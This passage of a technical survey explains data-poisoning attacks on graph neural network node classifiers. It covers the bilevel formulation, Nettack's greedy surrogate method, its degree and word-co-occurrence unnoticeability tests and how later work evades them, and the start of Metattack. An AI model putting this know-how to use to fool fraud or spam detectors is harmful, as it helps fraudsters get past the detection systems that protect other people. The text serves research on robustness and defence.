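# Graph poisoning attacks on node classification

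## Node classification and the idea of poisoning a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Node classification is the task of predicting a class for each unlabelled node from the nodes' features, the edges and a few known labels. In a citation graph, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. The features record which words occur in each paper, and the class is the paper's topic. Someone labels a few dozen papers by hand, and a program predicts the topics of the rest. In a social network, the nodes are accounts, the edges are friendships and the features are profile entries. The class may be something the account holder would rather hide, such as being a spammer.

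Much of this data comes from people with a stake in how it is classified. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) point to spammers who put false information into social networks and fraudsters who manipulate product reviews. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) describe a fraudster who fakes links to several customers with good credit to slip past a fraud detector. Such a change is a poisoning attack if it enters the data before the model trains, and an evasion attack if it comes after training, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because of how the models work, the same change can have very different effects in the two cases.

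### The graph convolutional network

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node as a list of numbers, which it computes by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Attack papers most often use the graph convolutional network (GCN), which *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced for classifying documents in citation graphs.

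Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, an $N \times N$ table for $N$ nodes with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Write $X$ for the feature matrix, with one row per node. One layer of a GCN turns the current representations $H^{(l)}$ into new ones:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

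*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) breaks the layer into three steps. The first is a kind of averaging. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that its average includes its own features. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees after that addition, and it scales each contribution. If node $u$ has $d_u$ neighbours and its neighbour $v$ has $d_v$, then $v$ enters $u$'s average with weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$. For example, a paper with three citation links gives its own features a weight of 1/4 and a neighbour with eight links a weight of 1/6. The second step multiplies the averaged features by a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which is learned in training and is the same for every node. The third step applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

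Kipf and Welling's standard model has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}XW^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

The softmax function converts each row of numbers into probabilities, so that $Z_{vc}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$ for node $v$. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v}$, where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $c_v$ is the known class of node $v$. Only labelled nodes appear in the sum, but the features of unlabelled nodes affect the loss through the averaging. In their citation experiments, Kipf and Welling used 20 labels per class and the feature vectors of all the papers.

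This design gives an attacker two ways to alter predictions. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node, so a change to a friend of a friend can alter the prediction. All nodes also share the same weights, so a change that shifts the weights can alter predictions anywhere in the graph.

Attack papers often work with a stripped-down version. Replace ReLU with a function that leaves its input as it is, and the two weight matrices sit next to each other and merge into one:

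$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2XW\right).$$

Wu and colleagues proposed this linearised form as a classifier, on the hypothesis that most of a GCN's benefit comes from the local averaging and little from the nonlinearity between layers. On citation and social networks, its accuracy was comparable to that of the full GCN. The classifier is logistic regression on the smoothed features $\hat{A}^2X$, a convex problem that standard methods solve quickly. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) gives the same derivation and emphasises the saving in computation, since a trainer can compute $\hat{A}^2X$ once and then no longer needs the graph. An attacker who alters edges cannot reuse that result, because each alteration changes $\hat{A}^2$, but can calculate the effect with matrix algebra. Zügner and colleagues had already used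 the linearised model in 2018 as a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains in place of the unknown victim in order to compute the attack.

### Homophily, and why victims retrain

Averaging over neighbours helps only if neighbours have something in common. The usual assumption is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. *LSGNN* (2023), which is about networks meant for graphs with and without homophily, gives dating networks as a counter-example. Most couples in them are heterosexual, so edges tend to join different classes. On homophilous graphs, the obvious attack is to link nodes of different classes, which mixes the wrong features into the averages.

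What the model sees in training determines whether such sabotage also corrupts the weights. In transductive learning, the training graph includes the nodes to be predicted, with their features and edges but not their labels, whereas in inductive learning the model first sees those nodes at test time. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) uses the inductive setting, training the model on only the labelled nodes and the edges among them. Its attack is evasion because it comes after the defender has trained on a clean graph.

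Node classification is usually transductive, meaning that the test nodes take part in training. Zügner and colleagues argued that changing a test node therefore also changes the training data, so an analysis that holds the weights fixed is unrealistic, because the victim will train on the altered graph. They added that the old division between attacks on training data and attacks on test data fits this setting badly, since the two overlap.

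The argument is sound for a graph that someone classifies once, or for a model that its owner refits whenever the graph changes. It is weaker for a company that trains on one snapshot of its network and keeps the weights for months while accounts come and go. An attacker who changes that network is carrying out an evasion attack until the company next trains the model on it, when the same changes become poisoning.

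### A four-node example

A toy classifier shows how much retraining can matter. The graph has four nodes, each with one numerical feature, and at first no edges. Node *a* has feature 0 and the known label "class 0". Node *b* has feature 1 and the known label "class 1". Nodes *c* (feature −0.2) and *t* (feature 0.4) are unlabelled, and both truly belong to class 0. The classifier gives each node a value, which is the mean of its own feature and those of its neighbours. Training sets a threshold at the midpoint between the values of *a* and *b*, and the classifier assigns class 0 to every node below it.

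On the clean graph the threshold is 0.5, and *c* and *t* are both correctly classified below it. An attacker who may add one edge joins *b* and *c*, which gives both nodes the value (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The old threshold would still classify *c* and *t* correctly, but *b* is a training node, and its value has dropped from 1 to 0.4. When the victim retrains, the threshold moves to 0.2, the midpoint between 0 and 0.4. Nodes *c* and *t*, both at 0.4, are then misclassified, even though *t* has no edges and the attacker never changed it.

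| Edge added | Value of *b* | Value of *c* | Value of *t* | Wrong under the old threshold (0.5) | Threshold after retraining | Wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | none | 0.5 | none |
| *b*–*t* | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 | *t* | 0.35 | *t* |
| *b*–*c* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | none | 0.2 | *c* and *t* |

The table leaves out four of the six possible edges, which do no harm with or without retraining. An attacker who assumes the threshold is fixed would pick *b*–*t*, which causes one error, and dismiss *b*–*c* as useless, but *b*–*c* is the best choice with retraining. Ranking candidate changes under fixed weights can therefore fail to identify the most damaging one.

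*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) shows a similar effect in a real network. The attack made changes to a citation graph equal to 25% of its edges. Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the altered one. Weights trained on the altered graph gave only 52%, even when used with the clean graph, so nearly all the damage was in the weights. An evaluation with fixed weights would have made the attack look harmless, though this is only one heavy attack on one dataset.

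### The bilevel problem

Zügner and Günnemann state the poisoner's task as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose outer choice (the poison) counts only after an inner optimisation (the victim's training) has responded to it:

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(G')\right).$$

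$G = (A, X)$ is the clean graph and $G' = (A', X')$ the poisoned one. $\Phi(G)$ is the set of poisoned graphs the attacker may produce. The function $f_\theta$ is the victim model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is its training loss on the labelled nodes. The "arg min" gives the weights $\theta^*$ that make this loss smallest. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the victim makes the errors the attacker wants. Some surveys, including *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), write the outer level as a maximum, which only flips the sign of the attacker's loss.

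In the four-node example, $\theta$ is the threshold, $\Phi(G)$ contains the clean graph and the six graphs with one extra edge, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is minus the number of errors on *c* and *t*. A real attacker usually doesn't know the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, so has to estimate the number of errors.

Jin and colleagues use one formula for both poisoning and evasion attacks. The inner problem uses the poisoned graph $G'$ for poisoning and the clean graph $G$ for evasion, while the outer problem stays the same. For evasion, the inner problem needs to be solved only once, before the attacker starts.

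The definition of the set $\Phi(G)$ normally includes a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. Jin and colleagues give a typical version, $\|A' - A\|_0 + \|X' - X\|_0 \le \Delta$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. Budgets are easy to misread when comparing papers because an undirected edge occupies two entries of $A$, one for each direction, so $\Delta$ altered edges mean $2\Delta$ altered entries.

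Two fundamental difficulties make this problem hard to solve. The first is the inner line. To evaluate a candidate change, the attacker has to know what weights the victim's model will learn after the change, and in general that takes one training run per candidate. Cora-ML, a common test graph with 2,810 nodes, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could connect or disconnect. At one second per training run, comparing all single changes exactly would take about 46 days, even if the attacker may change only one edge.

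The second difficulty is that the choices are discrete and too numerous to enumerate. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot nudge every input value slightly in the direction that a gradient (the vector of rates of change of the loss) indicates, as attackers of image classifiers do. Zügner and Günnemann put the number of possible attacks on the order of $N^{2\Delta}$. For Cora-ML, there are nearly eight trillion combinations of two changes. With a budget of 399 changes, or 5% of its edges, the number of combinations has more than 1,700 digits.

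Practical attacks make compromises to get around this problem. Zügner and colleagues train a surrogate model once, keep its weights fixed while they search for changes one at a time, and then check whether the attack still works after retraining. Zügner and Günnemann differentiate through the training run to obtain meta-gradients. Some later work on false labels targets models simple enough that their trained state has an explicit formula.

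### Who the attacker is

The formula leaves out the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. Results from two papers are comparable only if their threat models roughly agree.

Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one node or a small set of nodes, such as a fake account that the attacker wants classified as genuine. An untargeted or global attack aims to lower accuracy across all unlabelled nodes, which might suit a competitor or a vandal. A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chooses in advance. The model behaves normally except on nodes that carry this pattern, which it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats backdoors as a separate way of perturbing the data, alongside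 manipulating existing nodes and injecting new ones, though the trigger relates to the attacker's goal as much as to the method.

The attacker may add or delete edges, change features, insert fake nodes or falsify labels. The attacker's budget depends on the type of change. According to *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022), papers on edge changes usually limit the number of altered entries, while papers on fake nodes limit how many nodes the attacker adds and how many links each of them gets. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the "attacker nodes" that the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates the target itself, while in an influencer attack, the attacker manipulates only other nodes. Many papers add an unnoticeability condition, a formal constraint meant to keep the poisoned graph from looking altered.

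An edge budget alone can give an attacker unrealistic power. An attacker who may alter any 399 edges in a social network can change friendships between people who have never heard of the attacker. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, assume a more ordinary attacker, who hacks a few accounts and edits their profiles. This attacker may alter only a small number of nodes, none with many connections, because the most prominent accounts are assumed to be out of reach. Theirs is an evasion attack, but the restriction would be equally reasonable for poisoning.

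Papers classify attackers by their knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but they don't use all these terms consistently. White-box fairly consistently means access to everything, including the trained weights. In Jin and colleagues' survey, a gray-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training labels, and can therefore train a surrogate model. Their black-box attacker also lacks the labels, but still sees the whole adjacency matrix and all the features, and may query the victim model for its outputs. Wang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction.

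Papers disagree on what counts as a black-box attack. Zügner and Günnemann's attacker sees every edge, feature and training label but knows nothing about the victim model's architecture or weights. Jin and colleagues call this attack gray-box. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* classifies all poisoning as black-box, because no trained weights exist yet when the graph is poisoned. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* also uses "black-box" for an attacker who may have the full graph and the training labels. But in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a black-box attacker can only query the model on some samples, and so generally cannot poison it.

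Papers also differ on whether a black-box attacker can query the model. The attacker in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) relies on queries to read the victim model's output scores, and knows little beyond a target's own neighbours. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls its attack black-box because it needs no queries. Ma and colleagues forbid any probing of the model. They note that computer-vision researchers sometimes call this "no-box", and that the meaning of "black-box" varies a great deal from paper to paper.

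*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) has the most useful fix, which is to grade knowledge of the model and knowledge of the dataset separately. For poisoning, knowledge of the dataset is often harder to obtain. Anyone can download a citation graph, but usually only a social network's operator has its complete friendship graph. An attack labeled "black-box" may still require knowledge of the entire dataset. Zügner and colleagues defend assuming full knowledge of the data as a worst case for measuring vulnerability. That is a fair reason to study such an attacker, as long as the resulting damage isn't taken as a forecast of what an outsider could do.

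### The benchmark graphs

Three small graphs recur throughout the experiments. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation graphs, with words as features and topics as classes. PolBlogs is a network of links between political blogs from the 2004 US election. Its nodes have no features and are divided into two classes by political leaning. Zügner and Günnemann report the sizes below for each graph's largest connected component, the biggest part in which a path joins every pair of nodes. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

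| Graph | Features | Classes | Nodes | Edges | Mean links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,879 | 7 | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 3,703 | 6 | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | none | 2 | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |

The same percentage budget can allow very different numbers of changes in different graphs. Five per cent of the edges is 187 changes in Citeseer and 835 in PolBlogs, which has little more than half as many nodes. A typical paper in Citeseer has only three or four links, so a handful of new edges can outnumber a node's original neighbours.

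Papers also use dataset names inconsistently. Kipf and Welling tested their GCN on Cora, a graph with 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges that is different from Cora-ML, and on the full Citeseer graph of 3,327 nodes, which later work trimmed to its largest component. Attack papers sometimes label Cora-ML results "Cora", so accuracies listed under the same name in two papers may not refer to the same graph.

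## Nettack, an attack on one chosen node

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to make a retrained classifier mislabel one chosen node, the target. The attacker sees the whole graph, all the features and the training labels, but doesn't know which model the victim will train. In one motivating case, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and uses them to change the prediction for an account the fraudster doesn't control.

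### Attacker nodes, budget and objective

The attacker may change features only on attacker nodes, and may add or remove an edge only if at least one of its ends is an attacker node. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the changes must affect it through other nodes.

The rule for edges lets the attacker choose any node in the graph as the other end. An attacker on a social network with friend requests would have less freedom, because a stranger would have to accept the request.

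One budget covers both kinds of change:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

The condition $u<v$ prevents double-counting edges. Adding a word to an abstract counts as one change, as does adding a citation. In the main experiments, Zügner and colleagues set $\Delta = d+2$, where $d$ is the target's number of links, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. For a paper with four links, that allows six changes, enough to delete all four links and add two new ones.

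Write $v_0$ for the target and $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ for its class on the clean graph. The attacker wants to maximise

$$\max_{c\neq c_{\mathrm{old}}}\ln Z^*_{v_0,c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0,c_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

where $Z^*$ holds the class probabilities from a model trained on the poisoned graph. This is the gap between the best wrong class and the old one. For example, if the model gives the old class a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.15, the gap is ln(0.15/0.8), or about −1.7. Once the gap is above zero, the model misclassifies the target. The attacker doesn't care which wrong class wins.

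### How Nettack avoids the bilevel problem

Instead of training a model for every candidate change, Nettack uses a cheaper procedure:

1. Train the linearised GCN, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$, once on the clean graph, and keep its weights $W$.
2. For every permitted single change, calculate the gap that this surrogate would give the target, with $W$ fixed.
3. Make the change with the largest gap, whether it is an edge or a feature, and return to step 2 with the altered graph until the budget runs out.
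4. Train a victim model on the final graph and check how it classifies the target.

The surrogate's gap is easy to calculate. Softmax divides all of a node's exponentiated scores by the same number, which cancels out in a difference of logarithms. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq c_{\mathrm{old}}}[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

When an edge changes, $XW$ stays the same, and only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters. Most entries in that row are zero, because only nodes within two steps of the target contribute. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time, so the attacker doesn't have to multiply the full matrices again.

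Feature changes are even simpler to handle, because the gap is linear in $X$ as long as the leading wrong class $c$ stays the same. Adding word $i$ to node $u$ changes the gap by $[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0u}(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\mathrm{old}}})$. The first factor is the weight of node $u$ in the target's average, and the second is how much more the word counts towards the wrong class than towards the old class. Removing the word has the opposite effect.

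Nettack can therefore compute the exact effect of each change on the surrogate. A gradient would give only an estimate, and Zügner and colleagues found cases where it had the wrong sign.

Keeping $W$ fixed is the riskier shortcut. In the four-node example, an attacker who did this would have overlooked the edge *b*–*c*, which causes damage by moving the threshold. The risk is presumably smaller with a single target. The Cora-ML training set has about 280 labelled papers, and a few changes around one unlabelled paper should barely shift the weights that all nodes share. The results after retraining support this.

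The search is also greedy. Nettack never reconsiders a change, so it can miss a pair of changes that work well only together.

### Two tests for unnoticeability

Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget alone is not enough to keep a poisoned graph looking realistic, especially when the budget is large. Nettack therefore rejects any change that fails either of two tests.

The first concerns the degree distribution, which describes how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with $x$ links is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The attacker estimates the exponent from the list $\mathcal{D}_G$ of all degrees that are at least $d_{\min}$:

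$$\alpha_G\approx 1+|\mathcal{D}_G|\left[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal{D}_G}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

The attacker does this for the clean graph $G$, for the altered graph $G'$ and for the two lists combined. Let $l(\mathcal{D})$ be the log-likelihood of a list under the power law fitted to it. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda(G,G')=-2\,l(\mathcal{D}_G\cup\mathcal{D}_{G'})+2\left(l(\mathcal{D}_G)+l(\mathcal{D}_{G'})\right),$$

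which is close to zero when a single power law describes both lists about as well as two separate ones. (The paper's formula for $l$ has a plus sign before the term with the sum of log-degrees. A power law gives high degrees a low probability, so the sign should be a minus, and this is probably a misprint.)

Nettack accepts only values of $\Lambda$ below 0.004, while a conventional test at the 5% level would accept values up to about 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose a threshold that 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law would fail, reasoning that someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate too often than too rarely. But that percentage applies to independent samples. A poisoned graph is the clean graph with a few edits, so it passes much more easily than the percentage suggests. The test does have some effect, since without it $\Lambda$ kept growing as the attack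 made more changes.

The second test concerns words that don't belong together. Removing a word is always allowed, because it creates no new combination. To add word $i$ to node $u$, the attacker calculates

$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words the node had originally, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in the clean data and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is now the number of different words that occur with $j$. The sum is the probability of reaching $i$ by starting at a random word in $S_u$ and moving to a random word that occurs with it. Nettack allows word $i$ to be added if this probability is more than half its highest possible value, which is the same sum with every $E_{ij}$ equal to 1.

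Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which occurs with 100 other words, and "results", which occurs with 1,000. The highest possible score is (1/100 + 1/1,000)/2 = 0.0055, so the threshold is 0.00275. A word that has occurred with "bayesian" but never with "results" scores 0.005 and passes, while a word that has occurred only with "results" scores 0.0005 and fails, because words that occur with many others add less to the score.

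Without the test, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which no paper in that class contained. With the test, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already occurred 25 to 28 times in the class. These words are less conspicuous, but an abstract that gains all three may have started to describe a paper in "probabilistic models", another class in the same dataset.

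### Results on retrained victims

For each of five random splits of the data, Zügner and colleagues picked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly. These were the ten it classified by the widest margin, the ten it classified by the narrowest, and 20 chosen at random. The influencer attack used five random neighbours of each target as attacker nodes.

The experiments used three victim models, all trained after the attack. The GCN is similar to the surrogate. The Column Network (CLN) is another neural network that combines information from neighbours. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from the links, without labels or features, and a logistic regression then predicts the classes. The baselines were two simpler direct attacks. One follows the gradient, a method borrowed from attacks on images, and the other links the target to random nodes of other classes. The table gives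 the percentage of targets that each victim still classified correctly.

| Graph | Victim | Clean graph | Nettack, direct | Gradient baseline | Random baseline | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 84 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 76 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
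| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
| PolBlogs | CLN | 92 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

The direct attack transfers well to other models. It nearly always makes DeepWalk misclassify the target node, even though DeepWalk works quite differently from the surrogate. It is least effective against CLN. On the two citation graphs, the gradient baseline comes close to Nettack against the GCN and CLN, so Nettack's advantage there is mostly over the random-link baseline.

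Direct access to the target matters more than how well the attack is optimised. In every row of the table, linking the target to random nodes of other classes did more damage than Nettack's influencer attack. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk was more accurate after the influencer attack (91%) than before it (63%), which the paper doesn't discuss.

Zügner and colleagues also report that highly connected targets are only slightly harder to attack. Among targets with one to five links, the share classified correctly fell from 88% to 0.3%, and among those with at least 100 links it fell from 100% to 5%. But the number of changes allowed grows with the target's number of links, so the attacker could make 102 changes when the target had 100 links. Such a target would probably be much harder to attack with only ten changes.

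Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack when the attacker knew only part of Cora-ML, starting with the target's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. They trained the surrogate on that part, applied the resulting changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker had seen only 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers. The influencer attack needed more changes and about 75% of the graph.

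The 10% of the network used in this experiment is the part closest to the target, which is the most useful part to have. Some real attackers have similar access, since social network users can often look up friends of friends. An attacker with a random 10% would do worse, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Whether a defender would notice

Six changes are less than 0.1% of the edges in Cora-ML, and a whole-graph statistic is poorly suited to detecting such a local attack. *Structack* (2021) adds a second condition to the degree test, based on the local clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. This condition also compares distributions over the whole graph.

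Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tried to evade four such tests, including the degree test that Nettack uses. They used PGD, a gradient-based attack on edges, to generate four times as many candidate edges as its budget allowed. They then picked, one at a time, the candidates that raised the test score least. The scores fell by 64% to 100%. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect, and it became more effective under the degree test.

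Jo and colleagues also found that attackers could increase the number of edges by more than 10% before any of the four tests reached significance. This result applies less directly to Nettack, because they used the conventional 5% level instead of Nettack's far stricter threshold, and because PGD spreads its edges over the graph, whereas Nettack concentrates on one node.

A defender can do better by examining individual edges. Jo and colleagues ranked edges in Citeseer by how similar the features of the two connected papers were. For each of the five attacks they tried, a random original edge had an 88% to 90% chance of ranking above a random added one. They did not test Nettack, but the same check may work on the edges it adds if those also join dissimilar nodes.

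### Whether the node's class has changed

A small change to a photograph of a cat counts as an attack only if the picture still shows a cat, which anyone can check by looking. Graphs have no such check, and preserving the degree distribution is no substitute. If one link joins two papers in class 0 and another joins two papers in class 1, their ends can be swapped so that both links join different classes. Every paper keeps the same number of links, so the degree test cannot detect the change. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that repeating this swap can turn a homophilous graph into one where most links join different classes.

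To measure how often an attack changes the class, they generated artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a random procedure whose probabilities they set. Each of the 1,000 nodes gets one of two classes at random. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of a link if they are in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they are not, which gives each node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. The features are random numbers around a class average, and $K$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

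Since all the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the most likely class of any node, and no classifier can be more accurate on average than one that always picks that class. Gosch and colleagues count a node's class as changed when the attack changes its most likely class.

A few new links can be enough to change a node's predicted class. Each link to a node of one class multiplies the odds of that class over the other by about 4.2 (0.63/0.15). If a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class, leaving its features aside. Three new links to the other class change the odds to about 4 to 1 against, and Nettack's budget for such a node is six changes.

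The table below gives the optimal classifier's accuracy with and without the links, and the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed after Nettack used its whole budget on edge changes.

| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and links | Class changed, budget 1 | Class changed, budget $d$ | Class changed, budget $d+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 89.7 | 10.6 | 45.4 | 63.9 |
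| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 42.9 | 73.7 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 39.4 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 21.9 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 8.6 |

With the budget from the 2018 experiments and $K=1$, the class changed for 90% of the nodes. The figure is low only when the features settle the matter almost by themselves. (It also dips at $K=0.1$, because the surrogate is then so inaccurate that Nettack sometimes adds links to the target's own class.)

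Gosch and colleagues obtained these percentages by running Nettack against a model that ignores links. That model's prediction never changes, which forced Nettack to make every change it was allowed. A real victim model may misclassify its target much earlier. In the 2018 paper, the surrogate misclassified its targets after about three changes on average. The percentages are therefore not the share of successful attacks that were illegitimate.

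Gosch and colleagues therefore also measured "over-robustness", the share of a model's apparent robustness that comes from keeping the old prediction after the most likely class has changed. For a GCN under Nettack with a budget of $d$, it was 11.4% at $K=0.5$, 6.0% at $K=1$ and 0.8% at $K=2$. The GCN thus usually changed its prediction while the original class was still the most likely one. Those changes are real errors, which counts in Nettack's favour. The weakness of the 2018 evaluation is its fixed budget of $d+2$, which kept the attack going after it had probably succeeded. Stopping at the first misclassification would have given more convincing evidence.

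By the same measurements, a model that resisted Nettack completely would have an over-robustness of 28.4% at $K=1$ with a budget of $d$, so a defence's perfect score against the attack would partly reflect keeping predictions that were no longer correct.

The degree test made almost no difference to over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial graphs with power-law degrees, where the test makes sense, and ran Nettack with and without it.

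These results come from evasion attacks on nodes added after training. Whether the most likely class has changed doesn't depend on when the victim trains, so those percentages should carry over to poisoning better than the GCN figures. Jo and colleagues object that the analysis covers only artificial graphs with a known optimal classifier and is hard to extend to real ones. Gosch and colleagues do offer some indirect evidence from Cora-ML. They linked papers to similar papers of another class, and the median paper with one original link kept its GCN prediction through more than ten added links. They suspect over-robustness but can't confirm it without an optimal classifier.

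In these experiments, a node's "class" means the class that the altered graph makes most likely, which may differ from its actual class. A fraudulent account is still fraudulent after it gains links to six legitimate accounts, so if a company then clears it, the attack has worked. But the mistake isn't specific to GNNs, since even the best possible classifier would make it if it treated the links as genuine.

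## Metattack, an attack on the whole classifier

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, which matters little when the attacker changes a few edges around one node. An attacker who wants errors across the graph can't make this simplification, because most of the damage may come from shifting the weights. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann published the first poisoning attack on a node classifier's overall accuracy, which later papers call Metattack. It estimates how each possible edge change would alter the result of training.

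Metattack's attacker has the same knowledge as Nettack's. There are no attacker nodes, so the attacker may add or delete an edge between any two nodes. The main experiments allow changes equal to 5% of the original number of edges. Every node must keep at least one edge, and the changed graph must pass Nettack's degree test. The degree test barely weakened the attack on Citeseer. Any wrong class counts as an error.

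In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) had already differentiated through training to compute poisoned training examples for data without a graph. Zügner and Günnemann note that this earlier method had little success against deep networks on continuous data.

### A substitute for the unknown test labels

The attacker wants to maximise the number of errors on unlabelled nodes, but can't count them without knowing the true labels. Even with the labels, the count would be hard to optimise because it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. Zügner and Günnemann replace the count with cross-entropy loss, which changes smoothly, and try two substitutes for the missing labels.

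The Meta-Train variant maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that can't fit its own training data will probably do badly on other nodes too. But an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still misclassify many other nodes, so this objective can miss changes that damage only the predictions on unlabelled nodes.

The Meta-Self variant trains a surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as true labels, and maximises the loss on those nodes, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$. In the bilevel problem, this means $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$. On Cora-ML, this loss covers about 2,530 nodes with predicted labels, while Meta-Train's loss covers about 280 nodes with known labels. Meta-Self uses the predicted labels only to score the outcome of training, and both the surrogate and the victim still train on the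 known labels alone.

Peng and Xu (2026, *Surrogate as Teacher*) object that the attacker treats each of the surrogate's guesses as certain, regardless of the surrogate's confidence, and never updates them as the graph changes. The objection about certainty is sound, since wrong guesses misdirect the attack. The need for updates is less obvious, because a paper's true topic stays the same when the attacker alters its links.

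### Differentiating through training

To get a gradient at all, the attacker pretends that an entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ can take any value, so that an edge can be slightly stronger or weaker. The surrogate is the linearised GCN that Nettack also uses. It starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and trains for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

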